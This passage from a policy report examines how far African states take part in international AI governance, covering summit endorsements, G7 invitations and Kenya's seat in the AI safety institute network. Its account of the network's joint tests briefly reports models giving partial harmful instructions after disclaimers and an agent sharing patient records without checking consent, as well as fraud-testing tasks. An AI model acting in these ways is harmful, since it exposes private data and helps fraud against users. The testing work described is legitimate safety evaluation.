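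The seven states at the top are the members of the G7. No other state could be party to all seven initiatives, because one of them is a G7 statement. Two other states were party to the other six. *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, uses the same data to argue that G7 members largely drive these initiatives. That may well be right, but a count of endorsements cannot show who drove a text.

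The figure of 118 does not have this problem, because every G7 member is party to the other six texts and removing the G7 statement would leave it unchanged. It depends much more on what the advisory body left out. The body excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and regional initiatives such as the African Union's AI strategy. One of the resolutions was adopted unanimously, so including it would have reduced the figure to zero. The finding is therefore about texts that groups of countries write outside the UN, and it does not mean that 118 states have had no part in any international statement on AI.

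The rule about regional organisations matters most for Africa. The African Union Commission signed the Paris statement, and if its signature counted for the Union's members, every African state would have been party to the statement. The advisory body's stricter rule is better for judging states, since the Commission's signature does not show that the government of Zambia, for example, read the statement or agreed with it. The same rule kept EU members from being credited with texts that only the EU had endorsed.

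The advisory body's chart does not name the six African states that were party to at least one of the seven initiatives, but the membership and signature lists identify them. Egypt had adhered to the OECD Principles, South Africa belongs to the G20, and Senegal had joined GPAI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. None of the six was party to more than two of the initiatives.

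### A recount for late 2026

A recount of the same seven initiatives two years later gives the same six African states. No further African government is known to have adhered to the OECD Principles or joined GPAI. The Council of Europe's drafting group has finished its work, so the recount uses the list of the convention's signatories instead. The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories by October 2026, including the EU. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed from outside Europe, but no African state has.

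In a note to its report, the advisory body acknowledged that the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima process and the European convention were all open to new participants, but doubted that enough countries would join fast enough. So far, that doubt has proved justified for African states.

The counts change somewhat if the Hiroshima Friends Group replaces the G7 statement, as it does in UNCTAD's summary of the seven initiatives. Morocco then becomes the seventh African state to be party to at least one initiative, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each rise from two initiatives to three.

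Adding the Paris and New Delhi texts to the original seven makes a larger difference. Nine more African states are then party to at least one text, which brings the total to 15 and leaves 39, or 72 per cent, outside. But the number of states outside falls proportionally more in Asia and the Pacific, from 44 to 29, and in Latin America and the Caribbean, from 25 to 18. Worldwide it falls from 118 to 87, so Africa's share of the states outside rises from 41 to 45 per cent.

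Nine African states have appeared on these lists for the first time since 2024, all by signing a summit declaration. Seven of them signed only the New Delhi declaration. Of the nine, only Morocco has also joined a continuing group, the Friends Group.

### How counts go wrong

Even people who follow the subject closely can miscount these lists. Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African civil society group that works on digital policy, reported that only 11 African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration "out of the 92 countries that attended". India's foreign ministry lists 12, and 92 is the number of endorsers, including the EU and IFAD, not the number of countries that attended.

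The dates show that the missing African country was not a late signatory. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala followed within three days, and Colombia must have joined after them to make 92. An earlier copy of the list, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 entries. It includes Bangladesh and all 12 African countries, but not Costa Rica, Guatemala or Colombia. Anyone who knew the total of 92 was therefore using a list that included all 12. The mistaken figures give an African share of 12 per cent instead of 13.3, a small error that does not undermine Nalwoga's complaint that Africa was under-represented.

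Confusing attendance with signing causes larger errors. Nalwoga writes that a minister from Togo attended the summit, yet Togo is not among the endorsers. Chinese officials joined the AI safety discussions in Seoul, but China did not sign the ministers' statement. The Paris summit drew participants from more than 100 countries, though these included companies and researchers as well as governments, and only 58 countries signed. A count of signatures therefore understates how many African governments were present.

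A signature list can also make a refusal look like an exclusion. The United States and the United Kingdom are both missing from the Paris list, although neither lacked access to AI diplomacy. The lists alone don't show whether South Africa's absence from the New Delhi declaration was also a refusal. Nalwoga suggests that weak African endorsement of that declaration points either to poor consultation or to a mismatch between the summit's agenda and African priorities. Both explanations are plausible, but some governments may also have seen little to gain from signing, since the declaration mostly takes note of voluntary platforms and guidelines that countries can use without signing.

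Finally, the lists don't show how much work each government did. Rwanda and Guatemala each count once in the New Delhi declaration's total of 90, although Rwanda co-chaired the summit's working group on human capital, one of the declaration's seven themes, and Guatemala only added its name afterwards.

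## What records of the meetings show

Programmes, attendance lists, chairs' summaries and press reports show that African ministers took part in the wider meetings at the first two AI summits, while a smaller group of leaders with no African member met separately. These records help establish who represented each country and which sessions that person could enter, which is not clear from a country's name on a summit text.

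### Two levels at Seoul

The division is clearest at Seoul, where leaders and ministers issued separate texts. On 21 May 2024, leaders agreed a declaration and an annexed statement of intent on the science of AI safety. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the European Union and ten countries in both: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A day later, the ministers of 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed their own statement.

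The leaders at the AI Seoul Summit met online for less than two hours, and some took little part. The Japanese prime minister contributed a video message and Australia joined only the final text, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The hosts' choice of partners mattered more than who attended, and they chose no African partner. Singapore took part at the invitation of the South Korean president and the British prime minister, according to *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

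In the statement of intent, the leaders planned to share information about models and their risks, create tests together and develop "an international network among key partners". Kenya later joined the resulting network of AI safety institutes but had no part in the text that proposed it.

The ministers' statement set out a plan to identify the point at which an advanced model's risks become severe, and its signatories hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also wanted developing countries to take part in joint work on AI. African governments were party to this substantive safety agenda, though not to the leaders' plan for cooperation between institutes.

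Rwanda may have been the only one of the three African signatories to send a delegation to Seoul. It is the only African country among the 20 governments on the official participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Eight countries whose ministers signed are missing from the list, including Kenya and Nigeria. The Asia Business Daily's report on the ministers' session, *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, also mentions no African country except Rwanda. The list may be incomplete, or Kenya and Nigeria may have signed remotely, as Australia did with the leaders' declaration.

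### The same ten countries at Bletchley

Bletchley had the same division six months earlier, although all the countries there endorsed one declaration on the first day. In its programme for the second day, the UK government announced that the prime minister would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her international counterparts.

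The small group issued its own statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of the European Union and ten countries, namely the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The same group later agreed the Seoul Declaration. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) also mentioned the United Nations among the expected guests, but no African government or organisation.

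Britain did not publish its reasons for the selection, but close ties to the G7 fit it better than either technical capacity or democracy. The group dealt with tests of the most advanced models, which no African country produces, but the companies in the session were all American, British or French, so seven of the ten countries had no company there either. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) writes that the organisers had pitched part of the summit to "like-minded countries", meaning democracies. That would explain why China was left out, but not why Brazil and India were absent, since both are large democracies and were on the Bletchley attendance list.

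The group's members agreed that governments should ensure that outside testers evaluate the most advanced models developed in their territory, before and after release. The members planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where companies would offer the models. They would also "look to support" developing countries in building the capacity to run such tests. Kenya and Nigeria could benefit from both promises, but neither was in the group that decided their scope.

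#### What the wider meeting offered

African governments had more access on the first day. The UK government listed Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the confirmed attendees, along with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, and Rise Networks, a Nigerian social enterprise. The list predates the summit, so it shows who intended to come. A photograph in Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* shows the Nigerian minister Bosun Tijani and the Rwandan minister Paula Ingabire at the summit. A UK government press release from the same week quotes Kenya's minister, Eliud Owalo, but the quotation does not show that he was at Bletchley.

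None of the eight discussions on the first day had an African chair. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists the chairs as a Canadian and a Singaporean minister, two British officials, a Chinese scientist and three people from research and civil society organisations in the United States. The chairs had some influence over the record, because the British government discussed each session's summary with its chair. On the second day, British ministers chaired all three roundtables that the UK government summarised.

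The summaries also contain little information about individual delegations. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) usually attributes views to "participants". Participants pointed out, for example, that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects, and some mentioned the African Union's plan for a continental AI strategy. Either point may have come from an African minister, a British official or a researcher. Britain and its partners also announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. This shows that the host was considering African needs, but it does not show that African governments changed the declaration.

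The wider meeting at Bletchley gave the countries there a continuing role in a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. All of them supported the report and could nominate representatives to its advisory panel. In the programme for Seoul, the UK government described the ministers' session as a meeting of the 30 countries taking part in the report. Through the report, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda stayed connected to the work on safety, which seems to have helped them get invited to later summits.

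This comes closer to structural participation than anything else the first two summits offered African states. However, the panel advises the report's authors and does not negotiate declarations. Two hosts chose to link the panel to invitations, and their choice did not bind France. The ten countries in the leaders' group had no written right to return either. They returned because the next hosts, by informal habit, invited them again.

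### More African leaders in Paris

France held a much larger summit than Britain had at Bletchley, which about 150 representatives attended by the British government's count. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts attendance in Paris at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society on 10 February 2025 and a plenary for heads of state and government the next day.

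African governments sent more people to this larger summit. Dalberg's *The AI Action Summit 2025* (2025) mentions leaders from nine African countries: Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and Togo. It does not give their ranks, and "leaders" seems to cover ministers as well as presidents. Only five of the nine signed the Paris statement, so a count of signatories would leave out Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius and Togo.

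The African speaking roles that Dalberg describes were mostly about Africa. Ministers from Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo discussed data centres, skills, funding and harmonising policies across the continent. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa and the Kenyan company Qhala organised an Africa AI Village, where start-ups presented their work. An African Union commissioner also promoted the continent's plans on the day of the leaders' plenary, according to the African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025). These events were useful for finding partners and money, but they are weaker evidence of influence over the summit's general conclusions, because other people can settle that text elsewhere even when many ministers attend an African session.

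The African presence from outside government was clearly much larger in Paris, but it was not new, since Rise Networks was on the Bletchley list. Dalberg, which advises on AI in Africa, overstates the change when it calls Paris the first time that African participation went beyond governments and policymakers.

African states had their most substantial role in a new initiative on public-interest AI, which supports openly available data and models as well as technical training. The Paris statement, in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), names nine founding members: Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India and Slovenia. African states made up a third of the founders, compared with about an eighth of the countries that signed the statement.

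A government that helps found an initiative at a summit has a role that continues after the summit closes, unlike one that is only invited to the plenary. But this does not entitle it to attend the next summit or comment on that summit's declaration. Nigeria was a founding member of an initiative in Paris but did not appear among the endorsers in New Delhi a year later.

IEU Monitoring (2025) reports that the preparation for Paris also included five meetings with civil society, which drew more than 500 organisations, and a worldwide series of events that organisations could propose themselves. African groups could use these to raise issues early, although they still had to rely on the organisers to bring their suggestions into the drafting.

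### Fewer African leaders in New Delhi

India presented its summit in February 2026 as a platform for developing countries, so African attendance was a test of its aims. By Nalwoga's count, only Mauritius and Seychelles among African countries sent their heads of state, while Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. Nalwoga also reports that African voices were largely missing from the high-level sessions and decision-making forums.

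The two accounts suggest that senior African attendance fell from nine countries in Paris to six in New Delhi, even though the number of African signatories rose from seven to 12. The comparison is rough because Dalberg gave examples without claiming a complete list. Nalwoga's figures also need caution because the article miscounts the African endorsers. Seven of the 12 African countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration are not among the six: Botswana, Ethiopia, Gambia, Morocco, Mozambique, Senegal and Tanzania. They may have sent diplomats or less senior officials, or agreed to the text from their capitals.

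Rwanda had the most influential African role in this account, as co-chair of the working group on human capital. Such groups met before the summit, when governments had much more room to shape its agenda than a minister who arrives for the closing session. The role depended on India, however, and Switzerland does not have to offer Rwanda a similar one in 2027.

Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) finds that organisations from the "Global Majority", broadly the countries outside the rich West, took part in the New Delhi summit in a way they had not at earlier summits. The paper is an account of a workshop about the next summit, and the initiative is an alliance of companies and civil society groups. Nalwoga, by contrast, writes that the New Delhi summit sidelined African civil society groups and academics.

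Both judgments can be right, because India could have involved more organisations from Asia and Latin America without doing much for African ones. The Global Network Initiative also compares New Delhi with previous summits, whereas Nalwoga compares it with India's promise of cooperation among developing countries. Nalwoga mentions African participation in the preparatory groups and strong interest from African start-ups, so the complaint is mainly about access to senior discussions and decisions.

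### Guests of the G7

The G7 has invited at least one African country to each of its last four annual summits, but the choice has changed every year.

| Summit | Host | African guests | Was AI discussed with them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Japan | Comoros | No sign of it |
| Apulia, 2024 | Italy | Algeria, Kenya, Mauritania, Tunisia | Yes |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Canada | South Africa | Unclear |
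| Evian, 2026 | France | Egypt, Kenya | Unclear |

Japan invited Comoros, an island state with fewer than a million people, to the 2023 G7 summit because its president was chairing the African Union that year. In practice, Comoros alone represented Africa. *Africa Absent* (Tops, 2023) contrasts this with the summit Japan hosted in 2000, when it invited Algeria, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in the same month as the 2023 summit, but Tops's account of African business there covers security, food and development and does not mention AI.

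Africanews reported that Japan had left out South Africa, a frequent guest, for not imposing sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan invited India, which had not imposed sanctions either. But the report shows how an unrelated dispute can keep an African government out of a meeting where AI is on the agenda. A state with a standing seat would not face that risk each year.

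The strongest example of African involvement in a G7 discussion of AI is the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy. Pope Francis spoke about AI at a session for members and guests that also covered energy, Africa and the Mediterranean. Mauritania attended as chair of the African Union, and Italy chose the other three African guests. African leaders could join the discussion of AI there, but the G7's members had agreed the Hiroshima code the previous October.

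In 2025 Canada invited South Africa, then chair of the G20, but not Angola, then chair of the African Union. The Union's chair had been invited twice in a row before that, but this had not become a rule or even a reliable custom. At Evian a year later, Egypt and Kenya were recorded as supporting the statement on economic growth, not a text on AI.

Kenya is the only African country invited twice in these four years, first by Italy and later by France. No African country attended two summits in a row. A government that wanted to follow up on an AI proposal the next year would have had to find a member to raise it.

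### Who hosts and who prepares Geneva

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in June 2027, following Britain, South Korea, France and India. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced this in New Delhi and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates as host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The choice of host for 2028 may be less settled, since Swiss officials told a workshop in May 2026 that both the Emirates and Japan had expressed interest in hosting future summits, according to the Global Network Initiative.

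If the Emirates host in 2028 and the summits stay annual, an African country could not host one before 2029, and might then have to compete with Japan. Governments already closely involved in the series tend to announce hosts well in advance, and there is no published procedure setting out when or to whom a new candidate should apply.

The UNDP's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* shows that an African government can organise a large meeting of this sort. Rwanda brought more than 1,000 people to Kigali in April 2025, including heads of state, ministers and representatives of technology companies. The Paris statement had listed the Kigali meeting among the next milestones in AI diplomacy. But the meeting was a separate summit about Africa, and hosting it gave Rwanda no control over the New Delhi declaration.

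African participants have had some chance to influence the preparations for Geneva. The workshop in May 2026, co-hosted by Switzerland's communications office, brought together more than 65 people from five regions. The organisers moved it online after planning to hold it in Zambia. An African group asked Switzerland to treat African data as a resource that needs protection, and pointed to companies that train AI on it without the consent of the communities concerned. The group also wanted practical steps to give poorer economies access to data and computing power, not only another declaration supporting such access.

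Participants from several regions asked for travel funding and help with visas. Without these, an invitation to Geneva may be of little use to a small organisation. Swiss officials said that hearing from people and companies from developing countries was a priority. They had also raised the possibility of exchanges between African and Swiss universities, which the African group welcomed. None of this committed Switzerland to inviting a particular number of African guests or giving African governments a role in drafting.

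In August the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced the summit's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the appointment of Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as delegate for the summit. It named no African partner or co-chair. It also announced a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva, with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. An African ministry could use these to put forward a proposal months before the leaders meet, when a text is easier to change.

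Swiss officials are also considering how to make the summit series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work. This could matter more to African states than how many guests are invited to Geneva. If Switzerland and later hosts agree on rules for membership or regional places, some African governments could return by right. If they create only a permanent office to support each host, African governments will still depend on invitations.

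## Kenya and other African states as case studies

Kenya was a guest at Bletchley in 2023, and a year later it became a founding member of a network of governments that test AI models together. It is the only African state in the network, so it is the best case for examining how an invitation leads to lasting participation and what a country gains from taking part. Rwanda, Nigeria, Egypt and Senegal took other routes, and comparing them with Kenya helps to test possible explanations.

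### Kenya's envoy

In October 2023, days before the first AI summit at Bletchley, the UN Secretary-General appointed Kenya's Philip Thigo to his advisory body on AI, as one of six Africans among its 39 members. Kenya endorsed the Bletchley declaration at the start of November. In March 2024 President William Ruto made Thigo special envoy on technology, which Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* describes as the first such post in Africa. The envoy's office belongs to both the presidency and the foreign ministry.

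Opoku justifies the post by arguing that ordinary diplomats often know too little about the technology to influence negotiations. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that Thigo and his staff held talks with officials from Denmark, Finland, France, India and Italy, addressed the leadership of Kenya's armed forces, and ran a session for senior cabinet staff on using AI responsibly. The newsletter lists more meetings than results, but few ministries could keep up that much contact without a dedicated office.

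Kenya joined the Hiroshima Friends Group on 14 May 2024, according to the Hiroshima AI Process website, and signed the ministers' statement in Seoul eight days later. In November, Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

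In *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, Orwongo (2026) adds that Kenya and Sweden co-facilitated the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. This appears to be a mistake, since Sweden's partner was Rwanda when the process began and Zambia during the main negotiations. Even Opoku, who praises Kenya at length, claims only that Thigo's advisory body produced a report that informed the compact.

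### How Kenya entered the network

The network grew out of the statement of intent that leaders agreed in Seoul in May 2024, which no African state had signed. Kenya was the only one of the network's ten founding members that had not agreed to the statement, so signing it was not a condition of membership. Germany and Italy had agreed to it but did not receive their own seats, although the European Union did.

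Kenya did not need a finished institute to take part either. The European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the participants as institutes and "government-mandated offices". Thigo already ran an office with a mandate from the president, so Kenya could send him.

This explains how Kenya could join but not why it was chosen. The Kenyan coverage gives no reason. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, written for the government's news agency, and KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* both celebrate the country's place as the only African member. Kenya's signature on the ministers' statement in Seoul cannot be the whole reason, because Rwanda and Nigeria signed it too. Relations with the United States may have helped, since it hosted the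 launch, chaired the network at the time, and had received Ruto on a state visit that May.

### What the network does now

The network changed its name in late 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the network has refocused on the science of testing and that Britain is its coordinator for 2026. Kenya has remained a member through the changes of name and leadership, whereas African guests of the G7 have no continuous place there.

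The members completed their first guide to good practice in 2026, around the time they met in Seoul. It advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and getting a model to show its full abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists papers by individual members on questions the network had left open. The papers come from Singapore, Canada and France, and none is from Kenya.

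Kenya's documented work is in the network's joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes what each member did in the three published so far. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the November 2024 pilot, which found that a model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The pilot's report does not name the other contributing members, so Kenya's part in it is unknown.

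*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Kenya among the participants in the second exercise, published in February 2025. Singapore ran the main tests on two models, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenyan staff checked the Kiswahili (Swahili) answers by hand and wrote the analysis for that language. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes gave part of a harmful instruction after a disclaimer.

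Kenya did more in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and covered nine languages, including French and Telugu. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Kenya and France contributed new tasks and tools. The Kenyan team wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists 79 fraud tasks, so Kenya's made up about an eighth. Those ten tasks are the clearest result that can be traced to Kenya's seat.

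The Kiswahili chapter also shows that, without Kiswahili-speaking reviewers, the network would have had a much less reliable picture of how safe the agents were. Two other models used as automatic judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 40 per cent of Kiswahili cases, compared with averages of about 23 and 28 per cent across all languages. The agents behaved safely in about 35 per cent of Kiswahili tasks, compared with roughly 40 per cent in English. One agent shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

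### Whether Kenya has a working institute

Seah and colleagues credit the Kiswahili chapter to "Kenya AISI", and Adan and colleagues write that this institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. They find no public record of dedicated computing power for it, and no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules.

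*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists the network's other nine members as having set up dedicated institutes, but not Kenya. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) describes Kenya's participation as an encouraging first step, but says the country still needs the technical capacity for independent testing. Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, and so is unlikely to be misinformed about this.

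Kenya therefore seems to have a working team that can write tests and judge answers, but no demonstrated ability to run a test by itself. If a company released a new model, the Kenyan team might have to wait for a partner to test it. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published reports may leave out some of Kenya's work. They also find that Canada ran no models in these exercises, so low income cannot be the only reason for a country taking part without running models.

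In January 2026 the envoy's office was discussing a plan by Cassava Technologies, an African company, to install 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Kenya, intended for start-ups, universities and businesses. The newsletter does not mention setting any aside for safety tests. Besides computing power, the institute would need access to the models, which companies control.

### Kenya's influence on texts

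Membership may also be giving Kenya a role in drafting. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that Kenya was working on a declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom, which are also members of the network. Protecting children is a particular concern for Kenya. If the partners write the text together, Kenya will have more influence on it than a guest usually has on a summit declaration. Capital FM provides no draft of the declaration or date for it.

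So far Kenya has had more success with texts at the UN, where it is a full member. In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly, meeting in Nairobi, adopted a Kenyan proposal on the environmental effects of AI. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates opposed parts of it, and Orwongo reports that this forced the removal of references to water and energy use. Opoku still expects the study that the resolution requires to cover both. At the assembly Kenya could put its own text to a vote of the world's governments, which it has not been able to do at any of the AI summits.

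### Four other routes

The other four states have records of different kinds, and it is harder to trace results to them.

| State | Main route | Who carried the work | Known cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Summits, then the network | Special envoy Philip Thigo; the Kenya AISI team | – | Ten fraud tasks in the 2025 joint test |
| Rwanda | Summits | Minister Paula Ingabire; the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | – | Co-chair of a working group for New Delhi |
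| Nigeria | Summits up to Paris | Minister Bosun Tijani | – | Founding member of the public-interest AI initiative |
| Egypt | OECD | Communications ministry | No fee to adhere | OECD review of its AI policy and cooperation on a new strategy |
| Senegal | GPAI | Not identified | EUR 20,000 a year | A say over GPAI's members and budget; no effect on a text identified |

Rwanda is the only other African state to have signed all four summit texts. It also hosted the Kigali summit in April 2025, where African governments issued their own declaration on AI. Rwanda's attendance record probably made it an easy choice as a working-group co-chair for the New Delhi summit, although there is no evidence that India chose it for that reason.

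Nigeria joined the Friends Group 16 days after Kenya but did not endorse the New Delhi declaration. Indifference to AI policy is unlikely to be the reason. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) compared the strategies of 13 African countries and rated Nigeria's high for its attention to safety, noting that it includes a formal framework for assessing risks. Nigeria also remains in the Friends Group, so the missing endorsement does not amount to a general withdrawal.

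Egypt and Senegal engaged through the OECD and GPAI. Egypt adhered to OECD principles that include safety, but five years later Iluobe and Selvan rate its strategy low for attention to safety. On their reading, adherence evidently did not make safety a prominent part of national policy.

Senegal's strategy also scores low. Its seat in GPAI gives it the strongest formal rights of the five, but GPAI decides by consensus, so an agreed text does not show which member asked for a particular sentence. Senegal may have influenced GPAI's work without any public record of it.

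### Capacity, ties, interest and money

Administrative capacity as an explanation fits Kenya and Rwanda well. Both have people who follow AI governance between summits, and both have kept attending. Kenya went further in June 2026, when its Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI, described in *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The committee came too late to explain Kenya's seat in the network, but the envoy's office could help explain it, since it opened eight months before the San Francisco meeting. The explanation fits Nigeria less well, because Nigeria had an active minister and a detailed strategy but still did not endorse the New Delhi text.

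Diplomatic ties explain some of the invitations. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African states at Bletchley, all belong to the Commonwealth, as does Britain. That cannot be enough, because 18 other African states also belong and were not there. Kenya has since built ties with one host after another:

- The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* reports that the British High Commissioner highlighted a partnership with Kenya on AI safety.
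- Italy invited Kenya to its 2024 G7 summit and works with it on an AI centre for development.
- In January 2026, Thigo's office and the Indian High Commission were among the hosts of a forum in Nairobi that prepared for the New Delhi summit.
- Ruto and President Macron held a session on AI at the France–Africa summit in Nairobi, in the same year that France invited Kenya to the G7.

These ties are hard to separate from capacity, because the envoy's job is to build them. A government without such an envoy might have equally friendly relations with France but never use them to arrange a meeting about AI.

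Interest in AI policy also seems to affect whether a country signs. Of the seven countries whose strategies Iluobe and Selvan rate medium or higher for safety, six have signed at least one summit text. Only two of the six countries with a low rating have done so. But the ratings are the judgment of two researchers, and the summits may have shaped the strategies. Kenya, for example, launched its national strategy in March 2025, 16 months after Bletchley. Ghana is an exception to the pattern, since its strategy gets the same rating as Kenya's but it has signed none of the four texts.

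The five states' records do not obviously track the size of their economies. Rwanda has the smallest economy of the five and one of the steadiest records, while Nigeria's economy is many times larger. Opoku goes further and argues that coordination, not resources, separates Kenya from most of Africa. Opoku also runs an index that measures how well African governments organise AI policy, and so has a professional interest in that conclusion. The size of an economy is also weak evidence of whether a particular ministry can pay for flights and staff. Without figures for ministry budgets, the importance of travel money remains uncertain.

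Resources probably matter more after a country has joined. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. The network's tests show the same dependence, since Kenya supplied the tasks and Singapore the platform. But some testing needs few resources. Adan and colleagues describe Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that controlled its own study of speech recognition. The study used about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by an American foundation. Sunbird is not a member of the network, but it had more control over its study than Kenya had over the joint tests.

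On this evidence, a dedicated office and good relations with hosts best explain why Kenya kept being invited, though five cases cannot prove it. All five states were included because they took part in at least one forum, so we cannot tell from them how many governments had a capable office and friendly hosts but still failed to gain a place. A better test would include states that sought a place and failed, but GPAI does not publish its applicants and summit hosts do not publish the requests they turn down.

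### One participant and 54 states

Some of Kenya's work is useful in other countries where people use Kiswahili. It is also an official language in Tanzania and Uganda, and people use it in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo. A bank in Dar es Salaam could learn from the finding that agents handled fraud badly in Kiswahili. The same tests do not show how agents perform in Hausa, Amharic or Wolof. The pilot included Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, but its report records no African role in analysing the results.

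African governments also want different things from AI policy. Morocco's statements and strategy stress risk, whereas Senegal's and Zambia's strategies concentrate on development. Emphasis differs even within Kenya. The envoy's newsletter welcomed a view expressed at the Nairobi forum that discussion in developing countries should become less "risk-centric". Orembo wants African institutions to gather more evidence of harm, for example from credit scoring that excludes informal workers or medical translation that fails in local languages. Kenya could raise both concerns in the network, but a Kenyan delegate would need to ask Zambia how it ranks them.

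Kenya belongs to the network as a national government, with no mandate from the African Union. Europe has both national and regional representation, because France and the European Union each have a seat. Kenya has brought African languages and risks into the tests, but the other 53 African governments have no formal way to instruct or replace it.

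## Whether African absence shows in what the forums produce

Besides counting endorsements, the advisory body to the UN Secretary-General observed in its 2024 report that some regions' priorities rarely reach the agendas of the main AI initiatives. It concluded that this "signals an imbalance stemming from underrepresentation". If that is right, African priorities should be largely missing from the texts that few African governments signed, and should appear as more of them take part. The 2023 texts fit the first prediction fairly well, but the second is much harder to support.

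### Six African priorities in five texts

The closest thing to a common list of African priorities is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra that July. Six of its concerns are specific enough to trace through other texts:

- **Computing power.** Africa had 1.8 per cent of the world's larger data centres in 2023, and supply met only about a tenth of African demand.
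- **Training data.** Most public and private data is inaccessible to African developers, while a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans.
- **African languages.** Generative models work mainly in English, which the strategy treats as a threat to the continent's languages and cultures.
- **Skills.** The plans range from coding in schools to retraining teachers, and include measures to keep specialists from leaving.
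- **Labour.** Governments should study which groups of workers AI puts at risk and prepare policies for them.
- **Energy and environment.** Power cuts are common in most African countries, and new data centres should be "green".

The table shows what the Hiroshima code and the four summit texts contain on each.

| Priority | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
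|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | – | – | Access to "AI-related resources" | Support for computing projects | Affordable access to "AI resources" |
| Training data | Data quality, to limit bias | Privacy and data protection | Data management and protection | Support for data projects | – |
| Languages | – | – | In testing and throughout development | One item in a list | – |
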